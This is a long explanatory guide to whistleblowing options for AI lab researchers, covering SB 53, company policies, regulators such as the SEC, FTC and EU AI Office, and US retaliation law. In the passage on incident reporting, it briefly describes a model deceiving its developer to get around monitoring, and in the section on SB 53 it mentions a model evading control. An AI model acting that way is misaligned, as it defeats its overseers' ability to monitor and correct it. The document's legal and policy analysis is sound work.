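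The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the statute does not define a "reasonable" internal reporting process, so a company could put its own lawyers in charge, or an executive who might be the subject of a report. The statute also doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which is easier when fewer people may use the channel. It leaves out contractors, even though companies often hire them to test models. In January 2026 the Institute counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. The list is probably longer now, but companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so a researcher elsewhere may have to ask whether their company considers itself covered.

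It is also easier to qualify to use the channel than to qualify for legal protection. A researcher can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but SB 53's ban on retaliation applies only if her belief was also reasonable (the statute's words are "reasonable cause to believe"). Suppose she misreads a log, sincerely concludes that a model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and reports this anonymously without checking. She has used the channel properly. But if her manager works out who she is and fires her, she may have no claim under section 1107.1, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. If she had checked the log first, her belief would have been more likely to count as reasonable.

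Section 1107.1 protects reports to someone with authority over the employee, or to "another covered employee" with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A compliance officer who has no responsibility for critical safety incidents might not be a covered employee, so a report made only to that officer might not be protected under this section. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, has no such restriction, but it protects only reports of legal violations. A researcher reporting a danger that breaks no law is therefore safer if she sends the report to her manager as well as to compliance.

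### What the companies promise in writing

OpenAI's whistleblowing policy of 12 January 2026 is the most complete that a leading AI company has published. Anthropic published a narrower one in December 2025. At the end of January 2026, AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs, although all three say they have an internal policy.

| Company | Who may report | On what | To whom | Main promises |
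|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, interns, agents, contractors and anyone else providing services | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | For misconduct: a manager, compliance, HR, legal or the Integrity Line. For safety concerns: normal business channels, compliance or the Integrity Line | No retaliation for good-faith reports; freedom to report to authorities without telling OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer, through an anonymous system | No retaliation |
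| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for safety concerns and promises only to tell the reporter when the review is over. AIWI also noticed that the policy does not mention SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, or a separate procedure for allegations against senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice. It does go beyond the statute by not limiting the anonymous channel to covered employees.

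OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct "may have occurred" or that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed". This is much easier to meet than a requirement to believe that the company poses a catastrophic risk, so the nerve-agent researcher would have a better argument under the policy than under the statute. But she may not be able to enforce the policy. AIWI warns that such promises create enforceable rights only where the company says so explicitly and doesn't disclaim them in the employment contract, and American technology companies normally disclaim them through an at-will clause.

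Anthropic's narrower policy covers only its safety framework, and the company handles other misconduct under policies it has not published, according to AIWI. A researcher who believes that Anthropic misled a customer about something outside the framework would have to use one of those unpublished policies. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two more channels for employees: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The forum is a poor place to accuse someone of hiding results, because it is meant for suggestions such as an idea for a better test.

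Staff at the other three companies can read their own company's policy internally, but outsiders can't compare the policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) and *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) rely partly on companies' answers to a survey. Four companies answered yes when asked whether their policy protects reports made in "good faith" or with "reasonable cause to believe", without requiring certainty. The question treats the two standards as interchangeable, so the answers don't show which one a company applies.

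Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are publicly traded, so federal law requires their audit committees to accept confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about accounting. A safety concern would qualify only if it affected what the company tells investors. Google came in the bottom three in a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems, according to the AIWI campaign page.

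Employees may not trust internal whistleblowing systems even when they know about them. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at leading AI companies and found that many did not know or understand their company's system. One person it surveyed expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using it. A former insider said managers were automatically notified when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI campaigns on this issue, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to it, so these interviews can't show how common the distrust is. They are still a good reason to read the policy before there is anything to report, when reading it is unlikely to raise suspicion.

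Stelling and colleagues checked AI companies' safety frameworks for a speak-up culture, which they treat as part of risk culture. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with a quotation and their reasoning. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, the category that includes risk culture, was 20%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75% in that category, so a lack of known methods is unlikely to explain the low scores. However, the scores reflect only the commitments in the documents, and Stelling and colleagues caution that practice may differ. A company that treats dissenters well could still score badly if its framework doesn't say so. The study also predates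 OpenAI's 2026 policy.

### Refusing the work

A researcher who can't get the problem corrected may want to stop contributing to it. Asking for a transfer is usually safer than refusing, because it gives the manager something to agree to. The researcher could say, "I'd rather not put my name on this table, and I can take over the cyber tests instead." But the company may then give the task to someone who doesn't object.

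California law protects refusals only in narrow circumstances. Under section 1102.5(c), in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), an employer may not retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity "that would result in a violation" of a law or regulation. The rule on reports protects anyone with reasonable cause to believe that there is a violation, but the rule on refusals does not include those words. A California appeals court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that the refused activity must be one that would actually break the law. A researcher who reasonably but wrongly thinks a task is illegal may therefore be protected for reporting it but not for refusing it. This is a strong reason to report first and to ask a lawyer before refusing.

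The rule doesn't cover most of the refusals a safety researcher might consider. Retraining a classifier to flag criticism of the company's owner or supplying a model to an army may be lawful. Federal workplace safety law gives some protection to workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). This protection is mainly meant for dangers to workers on the job, such as the unsafe overhead screen in that case. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that its use in AI development deserves further research.

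Company policy can go further than the statute. OpenAI prohibits retaliation for refusing to participate in misconduct, which it defines to include intentional violations of its own AI policies. An OpenAI employee who refuses to help intentionally violate the Preparedness Framework can cite that promise even if the violation would break no law, though the same doubts about enforcing it apply.

### Acting with colleagues

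A concern raised by several people is harder to dismiss as the complaint of one difficult employee, and the group can check each other's evidence. American labour law may also protect them. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. An employee punished for doing so has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which can order reinstatement and back pay.

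The Act does not cover supervisors, a category that includes anyone who uses independent judgement to assign work to others or discipline them on the employer's behalf. Job titles don't decide this, so a research lead who directs two junior colleagues might count. The Supreme Court has also excluded managerial employees, meaning those who make or carry out company policy. The senior people whose signatures would carry the most weight may therefore be unprotected.

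The activity also has to concern the employees' own interests as employees, and product safety often doesn't qualify. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the NLRB held that the Act did not protect two nurses' call to a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had made it for the residents' sake rather than over their own working conditions. In *NLRB v. Local 1229* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's broadcasts. The technicians were in a dispute with the station over a new contract, but the leaflets didn't mention it.

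A joint letter that only argues that a model endangers the public has a weak claim to protection. A letter asking that researchers be free to decline weapons work without harming their careers has a better claim, because it is about their own jobs. Colleagues who care about both should include both in the letter and explain the connection. They also need to be careful where they organise. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include the "unauthorized creation/use of alternative communication channels", so posting test results in a private group chat would be unwise.

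### Staff letters on military use

The best-known success is from 2018, when about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and it then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Google removed that pledge in February 2025.

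In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Google replied that it was following its AI principles, and by August several signatories said they had received no meaningful response. The 4,000 employees who signed the Maven letter in 2018 were also about 5% of Google's workforce, so the share of staff who signed doesn't explain the different result. The Maven contract was small and due for renewal, and the resignations kept it in the news. By 2024 Google was competing much harder for government cloud business. In April 2024 it had also dismissed dozens of employees after office sit-ins protesting a contract with the Israeli government, which may have discouraged others from going beyond a letter.

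In February 2026, more than 300 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, a competitor that had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The signatories wanted their own companies to refuse the same uses. The government ended its work with Anthropic. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained limits on both uses. It is hard to tell whether the letter influenced those limits.

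Staff have had far more influence when nearly all of them were ready to leave. In November 2023, 738 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. They had a job offer and wanted the same thing as the company's largest investor. People objecting to a military contract are unlikely to have either advantage.

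### A first written report

A first report should be short enough for a busy manager to read in a minute and precise enough to still make sense in a year. It gives the fact, the evidence, the rule or commitment affected, a request and a date for a reply. In the invented example, if the 200 requests were about biological weapons, the researcher could write to her manager, with a copy to the officer responsible for the safety framework:

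> **Subject: Harmful-answer rate in the safety report of 20 March**
>
> The safety report gives 4 harmful answers in 200 on the biological weapons test. My run of 3 March, recorded in the evaluation log under that date, gave 12 in 200. On 23 March I asked which checkpoint and scoring rules the report used, and I have not had an answer. There may be a good explanation, such as a later checkpoint. Our safety framework commits us to reporting these results accurately. If the table describes the model I tested, it may also be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits. Could you tell me by 3 April which run the table is based on and who reviewed the scoring? If the table is wrong, please correct it before the release on 14 April.

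In the message, she accuses no one and acknowledges that there may be an innocent explanation. She names a law because California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of legal violations, and a vague concern might not qualify. The law she names has to fit the facts. SB 53's ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and, for large frontier developers, compliance with their safety frameworks. If the 200 requests had been about credit card fraud, she would probably need a different law or have to rely on the company's own commitment.

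A written report can also change the company's legal position. SB 53 makes an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", which would cover an honest mistake in the table. The company would have much more difficulty relying on that exception if it repeated the figure after an employee had explained in writing why it might be wrong.

The reply date should depend on how soon the release is. Ten days is reasonable if the release is three weeks away, but if it is on Friday, the researcher should ask for an answer tomorrow. If the date passes without an answer, she can forward the same message to the next person up, adding only that nobody has replied. In an anonymous report, she would have to remove "my run" and the exact date, and could write that the table doesn't match "at least one internal run from early March".

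## Reporting to an authority outside the company

If the company has not answered by 3 April, the researcher in the invented example may decide to report to an authority that can force it to answer. An agency can act only under the laws it enforces, so she needs to find one whose laws cover what happened. A financial regulator could take a report about a dangerous model seriously and still be unable to act if the company told investors nothing false. She can send the same facts to several agencies, though the law may protect her for some of these reports and not for others.

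| Body | What it can use | Anonymous reports | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Violations of state law, including SB 53; catastrophic risks | Possible, with weak guarantees | Subpoena records; sue for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | No guarantee | Receive companies' reports; no clear power to order changes |
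| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | False statements to investors | Yes, but an award requires a lawyer | Subpoena records and witnesses; seek fines and court orders |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Deceptive or unfair treatment of consumers | Yes | Demand records and testimony; issue orders and seek fines for breaking them |
| Congress | Anything | If the office agrees | Subpoena records and witnesses through a committee; hold hearings |
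| EU AI Office | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Yes, with a secure inbox | Demand documents; test models; restrict or withdraw them; fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | False statements to investors | Yes | Demand records; fine without a set limit |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Misleading claims to consumers | Usually | Demand records; fine up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
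| UK Information Commissioner | Misuse of personal data | Usually | Demand information; fine up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### A report required by law: the California bodies

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. Suppose the 200 requests were about biological weapons, and the company's safety framework forbids release if the harmful-answer rate is above 5%. The company could hardly call the difference between the researcher's 6% and the published 2% trivial, because a 6% rate would have stopped the release. If the required report gave the 2% figure for the model she tested, the Attorney General could sue, but nobody else could bring that case. The company might still rely on SB 53's exception for honest mistakes.

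The Attorney General can do much less if the company has accurately reported a frightening result. Covered employees may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such a case. If the company had published 12 in 200 and had no rule against releasing the model, the Attorney General might have nothing to enforce.

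The Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline and refers callers' reports to the agency responsible. The state's Labor Code requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, but not afterwards, so a researcher who needs to stay anonymous should have a lawyer make the call. The Institute says that neither the hotline nor the Office of Emergency Services has to guarantee anonymity or confidentiality, which slightly understates the hotline's protection.

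Companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most incidents qualify only once they have caused harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An employee who reasonably believes that the company missed a deadline can report that as a violation of law. However, she may have no way of knowing whether the company filed a report, and the Institute points out that this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have.

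In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch argue that the Office could do more by using its power to specify what companies' risk assessments must contain. Companies must currently assess catastrophic risk, but they do not have to report the details of any particular risk.

Outsiders can't yet tell how either body handles insiders' reports, because SB 53 doesn't require their first annual summaries until January 2027. Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted on AI harms that were already public. In January 2026 he opened an investigation into xAI over sexualised images of real people that users made with Grok.

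### An investor document: the SEC

If the 4 in 200 figure appeared in a document for investors, the SEC might be able to act. The ban on securities fraud covers private companies that sell shares as well as public ones such as Microsoft and Alphabet. To prove fraud, the SEC generally has to show that the company made a false or misleading statement about a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, and that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Under some provisions on the sale of securities, carelessness can be enough.

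A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The harmful-answer rate could be material for a company raising money on the strength of one model, if a rate of 6% would have stopped the release. It is much less likely to be material for Alphabet, which has dozens of other sources of revenue.

Misreporting safety work is often not securities fraud. Courts usually treat statements like "We take safety seriously" as too vague for an investor to rely on. A company that sincerely promises investors it will test every model doesn't commit fraud merely by abandoning the plan later. Silence is often lawful too. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's main antifraud rule does not cover pure omissions, only omissions that make another statement misleading.

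Investors can sue a company that describes a danger as hypothetical after it has already happened. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), a federal appeals court let investors sue over a quarterly report that disclosed no new risks, although Google had recently found a flaw that exposed users' private data. By the same reasoning, a warning that a model "could" help build weapons may mislead investors if the company's tests have already shown that it does.

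The SEC's AI cases have mostly involved companies that exaggerated their use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 for such claims. Neither penalty was large enough to qualify a whistleblower for an award.

### How the SEC programme works

The SEC pays people whose information leads to a successful case. The process has five main steps:

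1. The whistleblower submits a tip online or on a paper form. It should identify the statement, explain why it is false and describe where the evidence is. She has to do this before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the subject, because an award requires her to come forward voluntarily.
2. To stay anonymous and remain eligible for an award, she needs a lawyer. The lawyer checks her identity, keeps her signed form and submits the tip without her name. SEC staff then put their questions to the lawyer. She must reveal her identity to the SEC before it pays her.
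3. The staff decide whether to investigate. They can subpoena records and testimony, but they seldom tell a whistleblower how the investigation is going, and it can take years.
4. If the case produces sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice and whistleblowers have 90 days to claim an award. Staff make a preliminary decision, which a claimant can contest.
5. An award is 10% to 30% of the money collected. If a company paid a penalty of $10 million, she would receive between $1 million and $3 million.

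She would probably get the full $3 million in that example. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency presumes an award of 30% when it expects the maximum award to be no more than $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower, such as involvement in the misconduct. It can still pay less if she gave limited help. She gets nothing if the SEC collects nothing. In September 2025, this happened to a whistleblower whose help had substantially advanced an investigation.

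The SEC can also reduce an award if the whistleblower waited unreasonably long to report, as it did with eight awards in fiscal 2025. Reporting internally first isn't required, but it can increase an award. If an employee uses the company's whistleblowing, legal or compliance procedure and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her information as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report. An email to a manager might not count for this purpose, so she has another reason to send a copy to compliance.

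A researcher who goes to the press first also risks losing an SEC whistleblower award. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 podcast interview, AIWI founder Karl Koch recalled that whistleblowers who publish before filing with the SEC lose their right to an award. The rule isn't quite that strict, since information from the news media can still qualify if the whistleblower was its source. But the SEC might open a case based on the article before it receives her tip, and she would then have to show that the tip contributed something.

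Few tips to the SEC lead to an award. The agency received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people. That year it awarded more than $60 million to 48 whistleblowers and issued final denials to 275 others, so about one in seven of the claimants it ruled on succeeded. According to the National Law Review, the SEC awarded over $2.2 billion to 444 people from 2011 to the end of fiscal 2024.

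The SEC's annual whistleblower awards fell from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. One exceptional award of $279 million inflated the 2023 figure, and awards usually follow cases that began years earlier, so the fall doesn't prove that the SEC has lost interest in whistleblowers. However, Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* reports that the agency also brought fewer enforcement actions in fiscal 2025 (456, down nearly 22% from the year before) and concentrated on fraud that was likely to harm investors. The SEC is therefore more likely to look into a misleading safety table if investors stood to lose money because of it.

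### A blog post: the FTC

The hardest case is a figure that appeared only in a blog post. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk even outside required reports, so the California Attorney General could still act if the test was about biological weapons. If the 200 requests were about credit card fraud, SB 53 probably wouldn't apply, and the most promising federal body would be the FTC, which enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices.

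The FTC would have to show that the post was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A small business that chose the model because the post said it rarely helped fraudsters would be good evidence of this. If only other researchers read the post, it might not have deceived consumers, and possibly no authority would have power over the false figure. The SEC could take an interest if investors relied on the post, but reliance is harder to show for a post than for a document written for investors.

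The FTC has acted on a misreported test result before. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent tests had found 53% on general text. The order barred Workado from making such claims without evidence but did not fine it. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but each violation of an order can cost more than $50,000.

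The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This might cover a dangerous product even if the company said nothing false about it. Anyone can use the FTC's online form without giving a name, but the agency pays no awards and doesn't tell people what became of their report.

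### Congress

Congress is a good place to report a danger that breaks no law, because members don't need a violation to ask questions. A committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, but a single member or a junior staffer usually can't, so it matters which office a researcher contacts. Congress can't fine a company or order it to correct a table, but it can refer the matter to an agency or change the law.

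Congressional staff can agree to keep a whistleblower's name confidential, but she should get that agreement before giving her name. She should also ask a lawyer whether the law would protect the conversation. California's SB 53 protects covered employees who report catastrophic risk to a "federal authority", but the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term might not include members of Congress. The state's general whistleblower law does cover reports of legal violations to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing.

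In September 2024, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified about the company's safety practices at a public hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.

### The EU AI Office and its tool

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It opened a whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool to Report AI Act Breaches*. The tool is for people with a professional connection to a company that the Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors and shareholders among them.

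A whistleblower can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where she can follow her report's progress and answer questions without giving her name. The Office also runs a complaints tool for the public, so she should check that she is using the right form. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires complainants to identify themselves.

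The Office's legal powers are unusually well suited to this kind of concern. Companies whose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk must evaluate them and report serious incidents. Most leading developers, but not Meta, have also signed the safety chapter of a code of practice that commits them to sending the Office a report on each such model. If the 4 in 200 figure appeared in one of those reports, officials could ask for the underlying test records, and the company could be fined for answering with false information. The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, although companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures for reports received or acted on.

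A researcher in California can use the tool if her company offers its model in the EU, but she should see a lawyer before attaching anything confidential, because US trade-secret immunity doesn't cover disclosures to foreign regulators. She could instead describe the discrepancy and say which records the Office should request.

### British bodies

Britain has no general regulator for advanced AI, so a researcher at Google DeepMind in London has to find an existing law that covers the problem. The Financial Conduct Authority might take an interest in the 4 in 200 figure if it misled investors in Britain, and the Competition and Markets Authority might if it misled consumers. The Information Commissioner is more useful if the company trained the model on private messages without a lawful basis. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can act on some illegal or harmful content. In January 2026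 it opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images that users had made with Grok, after public reports rather than an insider's disclosure.

The government's AI Security Institute would be best able to understand the example, because its staff test advanced models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. But it has no power to demand records or stop a release, and it needs companies' cooperation to test their models beforehand. It might be able to confirm the problem, but it couldn't make anyone correct the table.

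### Shane Jones at Microsoft

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, tried several of these routes over about three months. He had been testing Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, and found that harmless requests could produce violent or sexual pictures. For example, the prompt "car accident" sometimes returned a sexualised image of a woman.

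According to AIWI's *Shane Jones*, Jones reported this through Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents, as his managers had instructed. The team replied that his concern fell outside its remit and that he should try OpenAI's website. Microsoft closed the case. Jones wrote to OpenAI and got no reply.

In December 2023 he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the product until it was safer. A manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded he delete the post. He did so "reluctantly", he wrote in a later letter quoted in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024). AIWI adds that he never received the explanation he had asked for.

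Jones then wrote to US senators, met Senate Commerce Committee staff in February 2024 and took his concerns to Washington state's attorney general. On 6 March he sent letters to the FTC and Microsoft's board. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* quotes his complaint that Microsoft had "refused" his recommendation to remove the product until it had better safeguards.

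Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had recommended its internal reporting channels, which Jones says he had already used. A spokesperson added that it had arranged for him to meet with its responsible AI staff. Both companies said they had investigated his report immediately and found no problem with their existing safeguards.

Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer. The FTC confirmed that it had received Jones's letter, but AIWI found no public evidence that anyone had granted his requests. The FTC doesn't usually announce investigations, so the lack of an announcement doesn't prove that it ignored him. Some of the prompts he had reported stopped working after the broadcaster CNBC reproduced his results. That suggests press attention had more effect than the letters, although Microsoft was also under pressure over fake explicit images of Taylor Swift.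 Jones still works at Microsoft, according to AIWI, and OpenAI later thanked him publicly for finding another flaw.

His complaint was difficult for an agency to act on because he alleged that Microsoft knew about the risks and had not disclosed them, which is harder to turn into a deception case than a specific false claim. The FTC's powers would have been better suited to a complaint that quoted an assurance Microsoft had given its users and included a test showing that the assurance was untrue.

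### Whether officials would understand the report

Many insiders doubt that a government would know what to do with their concerns. Ganz and Koch report that in a survey by AIWI, every respondent had little or no confidence that their concerns would be "understood and acted upon" by the government.

That result is less decisive than it sounds. Neither their article nor Koch's description of the survey's design gives the number of respondents, so "100%" could mean eight people or eighty. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that AIWI sent separate survey links for each company through its own network and also issued a public call. People who know a whistleblowing charity, or who answer its appeal, may be more distrustful than their colleagues. The wording also combines two questions. Someone who expects officials to understand a report but ignore it would give the same answer as someone who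 expects them not to understand it.

One respondent, whose words Koch paraphrased to protect their anonymity, would not contact the government without knowing the right person or agency. About half of respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something was a serious risk. AIWI has since started a larger survey with Coventry University, open to employees of six leading companies. To screen out impostors, it includes questions that only their employees should be able to answer.

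Governments have added some expertise since Koch described these results in 2025. The EU tool opened that November, and the AI Office, which runs it, has more than 125 staff. California's Attorney General announced that his office was hiring an AI expert, according to Ganz and Koch, but one is few for a state with so many AI companies. The SEC set up a unit of about 30 people for cyber fraud and emerging technologies in February 2025, but it replaced an existing unit.

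The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* draws on a 2026 survey of 111 national security experts. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one of the report's main findings is that the US government cannot verify what leading AI companies claim about their models.

A researcher should therefore write for a capable investigator who has never seen an evaluation log. In the example, she could attach the published page that reports 4 harmful answers in 200 and explain in one sentence that her own test found three times as many. She could then name the relevant law, say which log entry to request and who controls it, and give the release date. The investigator could request that entry on the first day without deciding who is right about the science.

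## Protection from retaliation in United States law

Suppose the researcher sends her report to the California Attorney General on Monday and the company dismisses her on Friday. She works at will, so the company needs no reason to dismiss her, and no general American statute protects whistleblowers in private companies. She needs a specific statute that makes this dismissal unlawful, and she has to meet all of its requirements. The statutes differ on who may report, what the report must be about, who must receive it and what the employee gets if she wins.

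| Law | Who | About what | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of law | Government; a manager; a colleague who can investigate or fix it | Damages, legal fees, early court orders, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53 (Labor Code 1107.1) | Covered employees | Dangers from catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | State Attorney General; a federal authority; a manager; another covered employee who can investigate or fix it | Damages, legal fees, early court orders |
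| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud on shareholders and some other fraud | Federal agencies; Congress; a manager; a colleague who can investigate | Job back, back pay, legal costs |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees who have reported to the SEC | Violations of securities law | The SEC | Job back, double back pay, legal costs |
| Federal contractor law | Employees of federal contractors | Dangers to the public; violations tied to a contract | Congress; inspectors general; some other officials; managers who investigate misconduct | Job back, back pay, damages |
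| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law; dangers to the public | A manager; a public body | Job back, back pay, punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations of law; dangers to the public | A manager or director; government | Job back, back pay, legal costs |

### California's general law

Section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that the information they report shows a violation of a statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. In the invented example, the researcher believes that the published figure of 4 harmful answers in 200 breaks SB 53's ban on false statements, so the section covers her report.

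The wording reproduced in Tofigh Law's *Section § 1101* protects a report "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so a company can't rely on the argument that it pays a safety researcher to report bad results. The section also protects someone whom the employer suspects of reporting, or expects to report, which matters if a company goes looking for an anonymous whistleblower and punishes the wrong person.

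The law can protect a report even if its recipient already knew about the violation. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a bar worker complained to the owner that he owed her wages, which he presumably knew. The California Supreme Court held that the law protected her complaint. By the same reasoning, a researcher can make a protected report to the manager who falsified the table, although doing so may not be wise.

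The Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for not protecting family members, since spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 partly fills this gap by barring employers from punishing an employee because a relative made a protected report.

### Proving that the report was the reason

An employer will almost always give another reason for the dismissal. In California, the employee first has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor, meaning one of the reasons but not necessarily the main one. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee for legitimate reasons even without the report. "Clear and convincing" means highly probable, which is a higher standard than "more likely than not" but lower than the criminal standard.

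Suppose the company cuts two jobs from the researcher's team of ten, including hers, three months after her report. Her manager ranked her fourth before the report and now ranks her ninth, noting that she "isn't supportive of the launch". The note and the fall in rank would be good evidence that the report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need strong evidence that she would have been in the bottom two anyway, such as a series of missed deadlines recorded before her report. If the company had closed the whole team, including the nine people who had reported nothing, it would have a much better defence.

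In January 2022, the California Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* that employees suing under section 1102.5 don't have to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext, as some courts had required under an older federal test (Seyfarth, *Cal-Peculiarities*, 2022). Lawson, a salesman, alleged that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG wouldn't have to buy it back from a retailer. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG later dismissed him for poor performance. Under the California test, an employee like him can win even if his performance really was poor, provided the report contributed to the dismissal and the company can't show that it would have fired him for his performance alone.

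California has a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a protected report, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy it. The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which refers to the chapter containing section 1102.5 but not to the chapter that SB 53 added, so it may not help a researcher who reported only a danger. An employer can also avoid the presumption by waiting more than 90 days to act.

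An employee who wins under section 1102.5 can recover damages and legal fees, and the employer may owe a penalty of up to $10,000. Employees generally have three years to sue, according to the law firm Greenberg Gross, but normally only one year to file a complaint with the state's Labor Commissioner.

### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk. In the text published by FindLaw, each part of the definition of catastrophic risk excludes something a researcher might worry about.

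The risk must be "foreseeable and material". The statute gives no percentage, so a researcher can't tell whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass deaths is enough. The potential harm must also be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a model that would foreseeably kill 49 people would not meet this threshold.

The harm must also arise "from a single incident". If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 200 people one at a time over a year, no single incident would reach the threshold. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't meet that last condition, however large it is. The definition also excludes risks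 from lawful activity of the federal government and from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form elsewhere. A company could use the exclusion for public information against a researcher who tests whether a model helps with biological weapons, by arguing that the model only repeated a textbook.

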